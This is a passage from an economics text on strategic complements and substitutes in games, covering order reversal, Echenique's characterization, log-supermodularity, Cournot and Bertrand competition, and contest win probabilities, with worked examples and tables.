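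Barthel and Hoffmann show that a ranking that puts medium effort above both low and high cannot work if payoffs have strictly increasing or decreasing differences for each pair of players. Any new order that compares the same pairs of actions, and again gives each player increasing differences with all rivals or decreasing differences with all, must either keep or reverse each player's original order. This result depends on comparing the sizes of gains. If only their direction matters, other orders can work. Barthel and Hoffmann give a two-player example in which ranking the middle action highest turns complements into substitutes, but they leave open which other orders can do this.

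### Adding players to reverse a link

Conversely, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding games with strategic complements into games with strategic substitutes*, prove that every game of complements fits inside a larger game of substitutes, provided that each player's actions are single numbers or lists of numbers, ordered in the usual way. Removing the added players' actions from the larger game's equilibria leaves the pure equilibria of the original game.

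The added "bridge" players make every best reply fall as the action it responds to rises. In the earlier race of complements, each player's best reply was 2 plus half of the other's effort, and both chose 4 in equilibrium. Now each racer has a bridge player who wants to choose 10 minus that racer's effort, and each racer responds to the other's bridge player instead of to the other racer. The racer's best reply becomes 7 minus half of that bridge player's action. In equilibrium the racers still choose 4, and the bridge players choose 6.

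Barthel and Hoffmann report that Cao and colleagues conclude from the embedding that substitutes are the more fundamental class. Barthel and Hoffmann object that the embedding game is a different game, with more players and possibly different payoffs. Their objection seems right. The embedding also doesn't help with a race among three substitutes, since it only converts complements into substitutes. It does explain why theorems about substitutes in general have to be weak, because they must hold for every game of complements embedded as a game of substitutes, and also for games without pure equilibria. The middle racer above is a natural bridge player. Once we account for its response, the two outside racers act as complements.

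### Some order nearly always works

So far an order has ranked each player's own actions. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, allows much more freedom. His orders rank whole profiles, which list every player's action. A profile's joint best reply lists each player's best reply to the others' actions in that profile. Echenique requires only that the joint best reply rise as the profile rises, not that payoffs have increasing differences.

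Under this definition, every game with two or more pure equilibria has strategic complementarities. For example, suppose three firms face a market with room for one, where launching earns a firm 1 if no other firm launches and loses it 1 otherwise. The three firms' launches are mutual substitutes, so no order reversal makes the game supermodular. But the game has three equilibria, each with one firm launching alone. One order that meets the definition puts "firm 1 alone" below every other profile and "firm 2 alone" above every other, and leaves the remaining six unranked among themselves. Every comparison then involves the top or bottom profile, and each of these is its own best reply, so replacing two ranked profiles with their best replies never reverses their ranking.

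The theorem that all rationalizable play lies between the smallest and the largest equilibrium still holds in this order, but it rules nothing out, since every profile lies between them. Echenique shows that a more informative order does not always exist. Suppose two firms want to adopt the same standard, A or B. If the first starts at A and the second at B, their best replies are B and A, and the best replies to those are A and B again. Neither of these mismatched profiles can rank below the other, because best replies would then reverse their ranking instead of preserving it. The two equilibria must therefore be the smallest and largest of the four profiles.

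When a game has a single equilibrium and best replies are unique, Echenique proves that all profiles can be ranked in a single line so that the joint best reply is increasing exactly when simultaneous best replies never return to a profile other than the equilibrium. In a finite game, such a ranking is easy to build by placing profiles higher the fewer rounds of best replies they need to reach the equilibrium. Profiles that need the same number of rounds are ranked by the profiles they move to next. Each round brings every other profile one step closer to the equilibrium, so best replies preserve the ranking.

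The three-firm Cournot race fails this test because the firms' efforts alternate between 0 and 4.5. The race passes if the firms respond to one another less strongly, for example with a best reply of 6 minus a quarter of the rivals' combined effort. The largest gap between any firm's effort and the equilibrium effort of 4 then at least halves each round, so there are no cycles. An order therefore exists in which this race has strategic complementarities, even though each firm still reduces its effort whenever a rival increases its own. Echenique gives an example of a zero-sum game for which such an order also exists.

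The result for a single equilibrium comes with qualifications:

- If players are sometimes indifferent between best replies, the absence of cycles is still enough for an order to exist, provided that there are only finitely many best replies to each profile. The converse requires a stronger sense of "rising", and the equilibrium must be the only best reply to itself.
- If some profiles may be left unranked, an infinite game can have rising best replies and still cycle. In finite games with unique best replies the characterization is exact.
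- In infinite games, the absence of cycles doesn't imply that play converges. Rotating a disc by an irrational fraction of a turn never brings any point back except the center, but no other point gets closer to the center either.

Echenique calls the finding negative because it implies that complementarity alone has very little predictive power, but he doesn't conclude that the theory is useless. Predictions in applied work come from complementarity together with the rest of a model's structure, and an order that refers to efforts is part of that structure.

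### Why an order built from equilibria cannot guide policy

The theorem about policy requires one fixed order in which a subsidy raises every best reply or leaves it unchanged. In the order with one equilibrium at the top, that equilibrium is its own best reply before the subsidy. Its best reply after the subsidy must be at least as high, and nothing is higher, so it remains its own best reply. With this order, the theorem therefore applies only to policies that leave this equilibrium unchanged.

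In the two-player race with a start-up cost, the extreme equilibria had efforts of (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5), and a subsidy to player 1 led to a single equilibrium at (5.4, 0). With player 2's order reversed, the new equilibrium is higher than (4.5, 0), since player 1 exerts more effort and player 2 still exerts none. If we instead build the order from the old equilibria, with (4.5, 0) at the top, the new equilibrium ranks below it, as would any other new outcome, regardless of the players' efforts.

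Building a new order from the equilibria that exist after the subsidy would put the old and new equilibria in different rankings, so it would not show which are higher. Constructing the order also requires knowing some of the equilibria from both before and after the policy, and anyone who knows them can compare the efforts directly.

Choosing a different order doesn't always help either. Echenique considers an equilibrium $e$ before a policy change, an equilibrium $e'$ after it, and a third profile whose best reply is $e'$ before the change and $e$ after it. If the policy raises best replies, $e$ must rank at least as high as $e'$, so no order can make the policy raise best replies and also place $e'$ above $e$. Observed responses to policy therefore restrict which orders are admissible, even though the mere existence of an order restricts so little.

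### How common rising best replies are

In the smallest games, the extra freedom adds nothing. Echenique proves that, ties aside, every game with two players and two actions each either has no pure equilibrium or has strategic complementarities. Suppose all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each player then has the same best action against both of the rival's actions with probability one half, a best reply that rises with probability one quarter, and one that falls with probability one quarter. A game lacks a pure equilibrium only if one player's best reply rises and the other's falls, which happens in one game out of eight. In all the others, reversing at most one player's order makes both best replies rise or stay the same. Supermodularity is harder to get, because reversing at most one order produces it only if both players' payoffs have increasing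 differences or both have decreasing differences, which happens in half of the games.

When players move more than once, best replies can rise in many games whose payoffs fail the usual sufficient conditions for complements. Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, study games in which two players each choose between two actions, see the result, and then do so again. A strategy has five parts, a first move and a plan for each of the four possible second stages. The games whose payoffs satisfy the usual conditions, even in the weaker form that depends only on the direction of gains, have measure zero, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs would almost surely fail them. The games in which best replies rise have infinite measure, though this doesn't tell us what share of all games they are. In one-stage games with two actions each, the payoff conditions also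 hold on a set of infinite measure.

The difficulty comes from plans for situations that never arise. A player may gain by planning a high second move after a low first move, but if its first move is high, that plan has no effect on its payoff. Under the payoff conditions, a strict gain can't vanish when another part of the strategy rises, so each player must be indifferent between its actions in two of the four second-stage games. Adding the mirror conditions for substitutes doesn't help, and with three players the indifference extends to six of the eight second-stage games.

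Feng and Sabarwal illustrate this with two firms that first choose between an existing technology and an expensive new one, and then between low and high output. Each firm has 32 strategies. Each firm's best reply rises with its rival's strategy, and two equilibria remain equilibria in every second-stage game, but the payoffs fail the standard test. So in a race with stages, payoffs that fail the test are poor evidence that the racers' best replies fall.

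## Taking logarithms and the curvature of demand

When reversing an order doesn't help, a modeler can look for complements by taking the logarithm of payoffs. Like any increasing rescaling, this leaves best replies unchanged, but it can change the sign of the cross-partial derivative. In races that take the form of a market, whether the logarithm has increasing differences depends mainly on costs and the curvature of demand.

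### Rescaling a payoff

Suppose we replace player 1's payoff $u(x,y)$ by $f(u(x,y))$, where $f$ is smooth and increasing. The new cross-partial is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(u)}{\partial x\,\partial y} = f'(u)\,u_{xy} + f''(u)\,u_x\,u_y .$$

The first term has the same sign as the original cross-partial. The second depends on the curvature of $f$ and can outweigh the first, but it vanishes at an interior best reply, where $u_x = 0$. Every smooth rescaling with $f' > 0$ therefore gives the cross-partial the same sign there, and the sign can differ only at efforts the player wouldn't choose. Since the test for increasing differences covers every pair of efforts, a payoff can fail it because of those efforts alone.

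For a positive payoff, increasing differences in the logarithm mean that, for $x > x'$ and $y > y'$,

$$\frac{u(x,y)}{u(x',y)} \;\ge\; \frac{u(x,y')}{u(x',y')}.$$

The step from $x'$ to $x$ multiplies the payoff by at least as much against a fast rival as against a slow one. So if the step does not lower the payoff against the slow rival, it does not lower it against the fast one either. Topkis's argument for rising best replies then works as before. A game is log-supermodular if every payoff has this property and the parts of each action are complements in the same sense.

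Economists call a property cardinal if it depends on the sizes of gains and ordinal if it depends only on which option is better. Increasing differences are cardinal, while Milgrom and Shannon's (1994) single-crossing property is ordinal. Single crossing requires only that if a higher effort gives a higher payoff than a lower one against a slow rival, it also does so against a faster rival. This holds whenever the payoff or its logarithm has increasing differences. Vives and Vravosinos point out that single crossing is difficult to check directly because it has no equivalent in terms of derivatives and may not hold for the sum of two payoffs that each satisfy it. In practice, people often establish it by finding a rescaling of the payoff that has increasing differences.

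We can take logarithms only of positive payoffs, which excludes efforts that lose money and, in many models, an effort of zero. Taking logarithms preserves the ranking of sure outcomes but can change the ranking of lotteries. For example, an even chance of 1 or 9 has an average payoff of 5, more than a sure payoff of 4, but the average of its logarithms is $\log 3$, less than $\log 4$. When the outcome of a race is uncertain, we must therefore average the payoffs before taking the logarithm.

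The bounds on rational play still hold, because an effort that does worse than another against every action of the rival also does worse on average over those actions, whether payoffs are measured in levels or in logarithms.

### Price competition

The simplest use of the logarithm is Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices instead of quantities. Firm 1 charges $p_1$, has a constant unit cost $c$ and sells $D_1(p_1,p_2)$, so for prices above cost

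$$\log u_1 = \log(p_1 - c) + \log D_1(p_1,p_2).$$

The first term doesn't contain $p_2$, so the cross-partial is that of $\log D_1$ alone and doesn't depend on the unit cost. The cross-partial is positive if a higher rival price makes firm 1's demand less sensitive, in percentage terms, to firm 1's own price.

Vives and Vravosinos call Bertrand competition between substitute goods a classic supermodular game, but not every version is one. In logit demand, a common model of buyers who each pick one product or none, the simplest version gives $\log D_1$ a cross-partial of $D_1 D_2$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two firms' market shares. This is always positive, so each firm's best price rises with its rival's. The cross-partial of profit itself is $D_1D_2(1 - m + 2mD_1)$, where $m = p_1 - c$ is the markup. At a market share of one fifth, it is negative when the markup exceeds 5/3. A best reply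 with that share has a markup of 5/4, so the cross-partial of profit is negative only at prices too high to maximize profit.

The product $D_1D_2$ is close to zero for a firm with a tiny share, so a small firm should hardly respond to a rival's price. Amiti and colleagues (2019), whose study Vives and Vravosinos cite, similarly found that in Belgian manufacturing, large firms showed strong complementarities in pricing and small firms showed none.

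If a firm sells several products, its own prices must also be complements for the theorem to apply, and taking logarithms doesn't help here. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) generalizes a result by Sandor that logit profits are neither supermodular nor log-supermodular arbitrarily close to equilibrium. If a firm with two products raises both prices slightly above their best levels, the cross-partial between them is negative for both profit and log profit. The firm's best prices still rise with its rivals' prices, even though its profit fails both tests. In the simplest logit model, the best markup is the same on both products and equals one plus the firm's profit per potential buyer, which goes up when a rival charges more.

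### Sums and differences

Many race models let the two efforts enter through their sum, as in Cournot duopoly, or through their difference, as in the arms race. For a positive function $g$,

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x\,\partial y}\log g(x+y) = (\log g)''(x+y), \qquad \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x\,\partial y}\log g(x-y) = -(\log g)''(x-y).$$

The minus sign is the one that order reversal introduces, since $x - y$ is $x + (-y)$. The curvature of $\log g$ therefore has opposite effects in the two cases:

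| Curvature of $g$ | Payoff $g(x+y)$ | Payoff $g(x-y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| log-concave | substitutes | complements |
| log-convex | complements | substitutes |

An exponential function has a linear logarithm, so it is the borderline case in both columns, and a player whose payoff has this form ignores the rival. The identity holds whatever $g$ stands for, including a win probability that depends on a player's lead.

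Multiplying the payoff by a function of $x$ alone, or of $y$ alone, doesn't change the cross-partial of its logarithm, so the table also covers payoffs such as $x\,g(x+y)$. Subtracting a cost can change it, because the logarithm of a difference doesn't split into two terms. The log test therefore suits payoffs that are products of factors. Subtracting a cost of own effort doesn't change the plain cross-partial, but multiplying by a function of own effort can change its sign, so the plain test suits payoffs that are a prize minus a cost. Cournot profits contain both a product and a cost, which is why researchers studying them needed both tests.

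### Log-concave demand and falling best replies

A Cournot firm that produces $x$ while its rivals produce $y$ earns $xP(x+y) - C(x)$, where $C$ is its cost and $P(z)$ is inverse demand, the price at which buyers take a total output of $z$. Amir (1996) applied the ordinal theory to this model in *Cournot Oligopoly and the Theory of Supermodular Games*. According to Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2010) in *On the existence of Bayesian Cournot equilibrium*, he showed that log-concave inverse demand is enough by itself to make outputs strategic substitutes in the ordinal sense.

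The proof is short and requires only that price not rise with output and that producing more not cost less. Take $x > x' > 0$ and $y > y'$, with prices positive, and suppose the firm does at least as well with $x$ as with $x'$ when its rival produces the larger amount $y$. The step from $x'$ to $x$ doesn't reduce cost, so it can't have reduced revenue either. By log-concavity,

$$\frac{x\,P(x+y')}{x'\,P(x'+y')} \;\ge\; \frac{x\,P(x+y)}{x'\,P(x'+y)} \;\ge\; 1.$$

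Against the smaller rival output $y'$, the step therefore raises revenue by at least as large a percentage. Revenue also starts higher because the price is higher, so it rises by at least as large an amount. The step's extra cost is unchanged, so $x$ does at least as well as $x'$ against $y'$ too. (If $x'$ is zero, the step earns $xP(x+y)$ in revenue, which is larger when the rival produces less.) This is the single-crossing property in reverse, and it makes best replies fall as the rival's output rises.

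The proof combines two effects of a rival's expansion, one on a firm's revenue and one on the percentage by which producing more raises that revenue. Revenue always falls, so a given percentage increase covers less of the extra cost. This pushes towards substitutes whatever the curvature of demand. The percentage effect pushes the same way if $P$ is log-concave. If $P$ is log-convex, it pushes the opposite way, so the two effects conflict when extra output is costly.

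If production costs nothing, a firm picks the output with the highest revenue, and scaling all revenues down by the same percentage doesn't change that choice. Log profit is $\log x + \log P(x+y)$, with cross-partial $(\log P)''$. This is nonnegative when demand is log-convex, so the zero-cost Cournot game is then log-supermodular in the natural order. The result also holds with three or more firms, where reversing the order of actions fails.

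### Novshek's condition

An older test works with the plain cross-partial. A firm's marginal revenue is $P + xP'$, and an extra unit of rival output changes it by $P'(z) + xP''(z)$. Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, assumed that this change is never positive. In terms of demand alone, the condition is

$$P'(z) + zP''(z) \le 0$$

for every total output $z$ at which the price is positive. A firm's own output $x$ is at most $z$, and $P'$ is negative, so the condition on $z$ implies the one on $x$. Concave demand satisfies it automatically.

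Novshek proved that, under this condition, a Cournot equilibrium exists for any number of firms, which may have different technologies and marginal costs that fall with scale. Benallou, Danau and Ziad (2012), in *On Cournot Markets*, list the remaining assumptions. Each firm's cost never falls as output rises, and it takes the lower value at any jump. Inverse demand is continuous and reaches zero at some finite output, before which it is strictly decreasing and twice continuously differentiable.

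With three or more firms, the proof relies on each firm caring only about its rivals' total output. Vives and Vravosinos state the general result, due to Kukushkin (1994). An equilibrium exists if each player's payoff depends only on its own effort and the sum of all efforts, and if its best replies fall as its rivals' total effort rises and include their limiting values. If the slope of each best reply is also above $-1$, the equilibrium is unique. The three-firm race with a crash program had no equilibrium because each firm cared more about its closest rival than about the other one.

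The published version of Novshek's *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (1985) contains a partial converse. If the marginal-revenue condition fails at an output that could be optimal, there is some set of firms for which no equilibrium exists. The condition is therefore hard to weaken if existence must hold whatever the firms' costs, though a particular market that fails it may still have an equilibrium. Benallou and colleagues give the example of demand with a constant price elasticity above one, which violates Novshek's condition at every output. Each firm's revenue is still concave in its own output, so the ordinary existence proof for concave payoffs works if costs are well behaved.

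### Two tests that can disagree

Log-concavity and Novshek's condition both imply falling best replies, but neither implies the other. When $P = e^{-z}$, the logarithm of $P$ is linear and so weakly concave, but Novshek's expression $P' + zP'' = (z-1)e^{-z}$ is positive once $z$ exceeds 1. When $P = 3 - \log(1+z)$, Novshek's expression is $-1/(1+z)^2$, which is always negative, but $P$ is log-convex wherever the price is above 1. Amir (2005), in *Ordinal versus cardinal complementarity*, makes the general point that although ordinal complementarity is the broader property, the global conditions on demand that guarantee the two properties are generally not comparable.

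For the second of these demand functions, if production is free, the plain and log cross-partials have opposite signs only at outputs too low to be a best reply. The plain cross-partial is negative everywhere, so outputs are substitutes, while the log cross-partial is positive wherever the price exceeds 1, suggesting complements. But at a best reply $P + xP' = 0$, so the price is $x/(1+x+y)$, which is less than 1, and both tests give substitutes.

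Amir derives necessary and sufficient conditions for falling best replies by imposing the ordinal test only at outputs on a firm's best-reply path. He also gives a counterexample in which best replies fall although the global tests don't hold, and confirms that a suitable transformation of profits can pass when both global tests fail.

*Cournot Oligopoly and Concavo-Concave Demand* (Ewerhart, 2009) generalizes both of the older conditions on demand. Its conditions hold if either marginal revenue falls as rivals' output rises or inverse demand is log-concave. A later version, *Cournot games with biconcave demand* (2014), illustrates them with demand that is nearly linear or has constant elasticity. Together, this work shows that a modeler can conclude very little from a sign change in the cross-partial without knowing whether it happens near a best reply.

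### A market in which quantities are complements

Let inverse demand be $P = (1+z)^{-4}$, and let production be free. The logarithm is $-4\log(1+z)$, whose second derivative $4/(1+z)^2$ is positive, so $P$ is log-convex. Each firm maximizes $x(1+x+y)^{-4}$. The first-order condition is $1 + x + y = 4x$, which gives the best reply

$$x = \frac{1+y}{3}.$$

Each firm's best response rises by a third of any increase in the rival's output, and in equilibrium each firm produces $1/2$. If outputs can't exceed 10, for example, the elimination procedure lowers this cap to 3.67, then 1.56, then 0.85, and in the limit leaves only the equilibrium.

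The plain cross-partial is

$$P' + xP'' = \frac{4\,(4x - 1 - y)}{(1+z)^6}.$$

The cross-partial is negative for $x$ below $(1+y)/4$ and positive above. The best reply, $(1+y)/3$, always lies in the positive region, so outputs are complements wherever the firm would choose to produce. The sign change therefore does not make the direction of the best reply ambiguous.

Now give each firm a unit cost of $c$. Profit is $x(P-c)$, so the log test applies to $P - c$ instead of $P$. Where profits are positive, it requires

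$$(P-c)\,P'' \ge (P')^2,$$

which for this demand function works out as $P \ge 5c$. Raising output is a complement to the rival's output only while the price is at least five times the unit cost. The next table gives the best replies at three cost levels. For comparison, the highest price that any buyer would pay is 1.

| Rival's output | Best reply, no cost | Best reply, $c = 0.01$ | Best reply, $c = 0.2$ |
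|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |

A unit cost of only 0.01 is enough to make the best reply rise and then fall. It peaks at 0.42 when the rival produces 0.69, where the price has dropped to five times the cost. The game as a whole therefore has neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes.

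The game still has the guarantees of a supermodular game after one round of elimination. Any output above the peak earns less than the peak whatever the rival produces, so no rational firm chooses it. If neither firm produces more than 0.42, their total is at most 0.85 and the price is at least 0.086, well above the required 0.05. The log test then holds for all remaining outputs except zero, which is never a best reply in this range. Each firm produces about 0.40 in equilibrium, and the best replies rise around that point. This works for unit costs up to about 0.026. Above that, the equilibrium lies on the falling part of the best reply, and above about 0.08 no rising part remains.

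The last column is the kind of case that Amir's 2005 paper describes. Demand is log-convex, and Novshek's condition fails for total outputs above a quarter, so neither global test of demand applies. But with $c = 0.2$, the price is never more than five times the unit cost. The logarithm of profit therefore has decreasing differences wherever profit is positive, and the best reply falls.

Losses don't affect this last argument. If a pair of outputs is profitable, so is any pair in which either firm produces a smaller positive amount. Every comparison in the proof therefore involves positive profits. An argument for rising best replies can run into losses, because it raises the rival's output, which can push the price below cost. In the column with $c = 0.01$, this happens once the rival produces more than 2.16, and the firm then produces nothing.

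### Why costs make falling replies typical

In the borderline case $P = e^{-z}$, the rival's output affects the best reply only through cost. If production is free, revenue is $xe^{-x}e^{-y}$. The rival's output $y$ multiplies revenue by the same factor $e^{-y}$ at every $x$, so the best reply is 1 whatever the rival does.

With a unit cost of 0.1, the first-order condition becomes

$$e^{-(x+y)}(1-x) = 0.1 .$$

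The best reply is now about 0.78 against an idle rival and 0.54 against one who produces 1. The rival's unit of output still cuts revenue by 63 percent at every output level, but it doesn't cut costs, so some output that was worth its cost at the old price no longer is. In the log test, $(P-c)P'' - (P')^2$ equals $-ce^{-z}$, so subtracting any positive cost turns a log-linear function into a strictly log-concave one.

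The slope of this best reply is $-(1-x)/(2-x)$, which lies between $-1/2$ and 0. The equilibrium is therefore unique for any number of firms, by the result for payoffs that depend on total output.

The same thing happens with any convex demand function, because a higher $c$ reduces $(P-c)P''$ without changing $(P')^2$. For the family $P = (1+z)^{-k}$, the log test for complements requires the price to be at least $k+1$ times the unit cost. As rivals expand, the price falls towards cost, so the condition eventually fails. Decreasing best replies require much weaker conditions. Log-concave demand produces them under any nondecreasing cost function, and log-convex demand often produces them once costs are large enough. Amir's 1996 paper explains in detail why economists regard decreasing best replies as typical of Cournot markets with production costs.

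Price and quantity competition differ in how cost enters the payoff. A Bertrand firm's profit is its markup times its sales, and its markup depends only on its own price. A Cournot firm's markup depends on both firms' outputs, so its cost can't be separated from the rival's action. Rising best replies in quantities therefore depend on costs being small relative to the price, as they may be for goods that cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to reproduce. A fixed development cost paid in advance doesn't affect the comparison between positive outputs.

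### Uncertain demand

When firms don't know demand, it is no longer enough for demand to be log-concave in every possible case. Einy and colleagues construct a duopoly in which the price is $1 - bQ$ for total output $Q$, or zero if that expression is negative. The market is large ($b = 1/4$) with probability one quarter and small ($b = 1$) with probability three quarters. Firm 1 knows which it is, but firm 2 doesn't. Firm 1's unit cost is 0.01 in the small market and 2 in the large one, so it produces nothing in the large market. Firm 2's unit cost is 0.01 in both.

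Linear demand is log-concave up to the point where the price reaches zero, so in either market alone, with full information, each firm's best reply falls as its rival's output rises, and an equilibrium exists. Under uncertainty, firm 2 must choose one output for both markets. Let $x$ be firm 1's output in the small market. While $x$ is low, firm 2 picks a moderate output that earns something in each market, and reduces it as $x$ rises. But once $x$ passes about 0.17, firm 2 does better by producing only for the large market, and its best output jumps from about 0.53 to 1.92.

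The best reply falls in each market separately, but it now jumps upwards. When firm 2 produces 1.92, the price in the small market is zero and firm 1 withdraws. Firm 2 then prefers to return to a moderate output, but firm 1 responds by re-entering and producing more than 0.17. The duopoly therefore has no pure equilibrium.

If prices could go negative, flooding the small market would be expensive. The cross-partial of firm 2's profit would be $-b$ in each market and therefore negative on average, and the game would have a unique equilibrium with $x = 99/400$ and an output of $99/200$ for firm 2. Einy and colleagues explain in a footnote that averaging over states preserves the cardinal property but not necessarily the ordinal one, so they don't use log-concave demand in place of Novshek's condition. A modeler who adds uncertainty to a race has to redo the log test on the expected payoff.

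### More firms in the market

The curvature of demand also determines how each firm responds to new entrants. In *On the effects of entry in Cournot markets*, Amir and Lambson (2000) found that in symmetric equilibria among identical firms, output per firm falls as the number of firms grows if inverse demand is log-concave, and rises if it is log-convex and production is free.

The zero-cost case follows from the first-order condition. In a symmetric equilibrium with $n$ firms and total output $z = nx$,

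$$x = -\frac{P(z)}{P'(z)} = -\frac{1}{(\log P)'(z)} .$$

If $P$ is log-concave, its logarithm falls more and more steeply, so the right-hand side shrinks as total output grows. If $P$ is log-convex, the right-hand side rises. Entry increases total output in each of these cases:

| Number of firms | $P = 12 - z$, unit cost 3 | $P = e^{-z}$, unit cost 0.1 | $P = (1+z)^{-4}$, no cost | $P = (1+z)^{-4}$, unit cost 0.01 |
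|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.43 | at the upper limit | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.37 | at the upper limit | 0.33 |

In the third case, a firm's best reply is (1 + R)/3, where R is its rivals' total output. If three rivals each produce as much as the firm does, its best reply is always more than its current output, so every firm expands until it reaches the model's upper limit. A model with log-convex demand and no costs can therefore produce an all-out race just because a fourth firm has joined. With a unit cost of one percent of the highest price, this no longer happens. Output per firm then rises as firms join, up to the third, and falls from the fourth onwards.

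Whether output per firm falls as firms enter matters for entry policy. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) found that free entry tends to bring too many firms into a market when entrants take business from incumbents, so that each firm's output falls as the number of firms grows. Vives and Vravosinos report that Amir and colleagues (2014) extended this finding, building on the work of Amir and Lambson. They add that the tendency may be reversed if the firms have common shareholders before they enter, but not if they acquire them afterwards. Log-concave demand guarantees that output per firm falls with entry. With log-convex demand and very low costs, incumbents produce more when a new firm enters, so the argument that free entry brings in too many firms doesn't apply.

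## The curvature of the win probability and the form of costs

In a contest for a single prize, the win probability plays the role that demand plays in a market. In its two most common forms, its logarithm meets the condition for complements. This determines how racers respond to each other only if the rest of the payoff multiplies the win probability. If the model instead subtracts the cost of effort, the racer who is ahead and the one who is behind respond in opposite directions.

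### Ratio and difference forms

The ratio form gives player 1 a winning chance of $p = x/(x+y)$, its share of total effort. Only relative effort matters, so efforts of 1 and 2 give the same odds as efforts of 10 and 20. In the difference form, each racer's result is its effort plus luck, and player 1 wins if its lead in effort, $x-y$, exceeds the rival's advantage in luck. Its chance of winning is $p = F(x-y)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of that advantage.

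A common choice for $F$ is the logistic distribution, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces to Hirshleifer (1989). Skaperdas (1996) derived a family of win probabilities from axioms, and within that family only the logistic form leaves the odds unchanged when every contestant adds the same amount of effort. An idle racer can still win under the logistic form, whereas under the ratio form it has no chance against an active rival.

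For the ratio form, $\log p = \log x - \log(x+y)$, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial x\,\partial y} = \frac{1}{(x+y)^2} > 0 .$$

For the difference form, the cross-partial of $\log F(x-y)$ is $-(\log F)''(x-y)$, which is nonnegative if $F$ is log-concave. Player 2 wins with probability $1-F$, so player 2's test requires $1-F$ to be log-concave too. Both are log-concave whenever the density of $F$ is, as with the normal, logistic, uniform, triangular, Laplace and Gumbel distributions. If the racers' luck terms are independent and have log-concave densities, their difference also has a log-concave density. In the logistic case with unit scale, the cross-partial is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the racers are evenly matched.

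Distributions with fat tails can fail the test. With a Cauchy distribution, $F$ is log-convex far enough to the left, and the log cross-partial turns negative for a racer who trails by more than about 0.43 times the distribution's scale. Catching up then depends almost entirely on a rare lucky draw, and falling further behind reduces even the percentage gain in win probability from extra effort.

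Both players can pass the log test at once, even though one of them is certain to win and their plain cross-partials therefore have opposite signs. Taking the logarithm adds a second term:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial x\,\partial y} = \frac{p_{xy}}{p} - \frac{p_x\,p_y}{p^2}.$$

A player's own effort raises $p$ and the rival's effort lowers it, so the second term is positive for both players. It arises because a given gain in the chance of winning is a larger percentage gain for a player whose chance is low.

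The same result holds for a product payoff $p(x,y)\,s(x)$, where $s(x)$ might be the chance that a developer working at speed $x$ avoids a disaster. Because $s(x)$ depends only on the player's own effort, it does not affect the log test, whatever its shape. The race is therefore log-supermodular if the win probability passes the test for both players.

### Subtracting the cost

With an additive cost, the payoff is $V p(x,y) - c(x)$ and its cross-partial is $V p_{xy}$. For the two win probabilities,

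$$p_{xy} = \frac{x-y}{(x+y)^3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{xy} = -F''(x-y).$$

The cross-partial of the ratio form changes sign where the efforts are equal. The cross-partial of the difference form does too if the density of $F$ is symmetric with a single peak at zero, because the density rises up to zero and falls beyond it. In both cases, an increase in the rival's effort raises a racer's marginal gain from effort if the racer is exerting more than the rival, and lowers it if the racer is exerting less. Dixit (1987) found this pattern in contests, where a favorite responds to a rival's extra effort by increasing its own and an underdog responds by reducing it.

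With an additive cost, an underdog's best reply falls as the rival speeds up. This holds on any payoff scale, because rescaling the whole payoff can't change the sign of its cross-partial derivative at an interior best reply. Uniformly distributed luck is a borderline case. $F$ is linear while the lead stays within the range of luck, so a racer with an additive cost doesn't respond to the rival's speed. With the same $F$ and a product payoff, the racer speeds up when the rival does.

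The ratio form with a constant unit cost is a Cournot model in disguise. Writing $z$ for total effort,

$$\frac{x}{x+y} - cx = x\cdot\frac{1}{z} - cx,$$

which is the profit of a firm that faces the inverse demand $1/z$. This demand function is log-convex, and it violates Novshek's condition everywhere, so neither of the global tests for falling best replies applies. The best reply is

$$x = \sqrt{y/c} - y .$$

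A player's best response rises until the rival's effort reaches $1/(4c)$ and then falls. At the peak the two efforts are equal, and the "price" $1/z$, where $z$ is total effort, is twice the unit cost. This matches the log test for power-function demand, which puts the threshold at $k+1$ times the unit cost, since here $k = 1$.

When racers differ, their best replies slope in opposite directions at the equilibrium. Suppose effort costs 1/2 per unit and the prize is worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Equilibrium efforts are 0.89 and 0.44. Player 1's best reply rises by half of a small increase in player 2's effort, while player 2's falls by a quarter of a small increase in player 1's. The best replies therefore cannot both be increasing, whether efforts keep their natural order or one player's order is reversed.

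This also rules out a potential function, another common tool. A game has a generalized ordinal potential if a single function of all the efforts rises whenever a player changes its own effort to its advantage. Ewerhart (2017) proves in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* that in such a game no two players' best replies can slope in opposite directions at a regular interior equilibrium. His illustrations include contests in which players value the prize differently. In the example above, a series of small changes in effort, each benefiting the player who makes it, can therefore return the players to their starting efforts.

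### One equilibrium, two responses

Two races with the ratio form show how much depends on the form of cost. In the first, speed puts the prize at risk, and in the second it costs money:

$$u_1 = \frac{x}{x+y}\,e^{-x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_1 = \frac{x}{x+y} - \frac{x}{2}.$$

The best replies are

$$x = \frac{-y + \sqrt{y^2+4y}}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = \sqrt{2y} - y ,$$

with zero in place of the second expression once $y$ exceeds 2. In both races each player chooses an effort of 0.5 in equilibrium, so someone who saw only the equilibrium could not tell them apart.

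| Rival's effort | Best reply, product payoff | Best reply, additive cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 2.00 | 0.73 | 0 |

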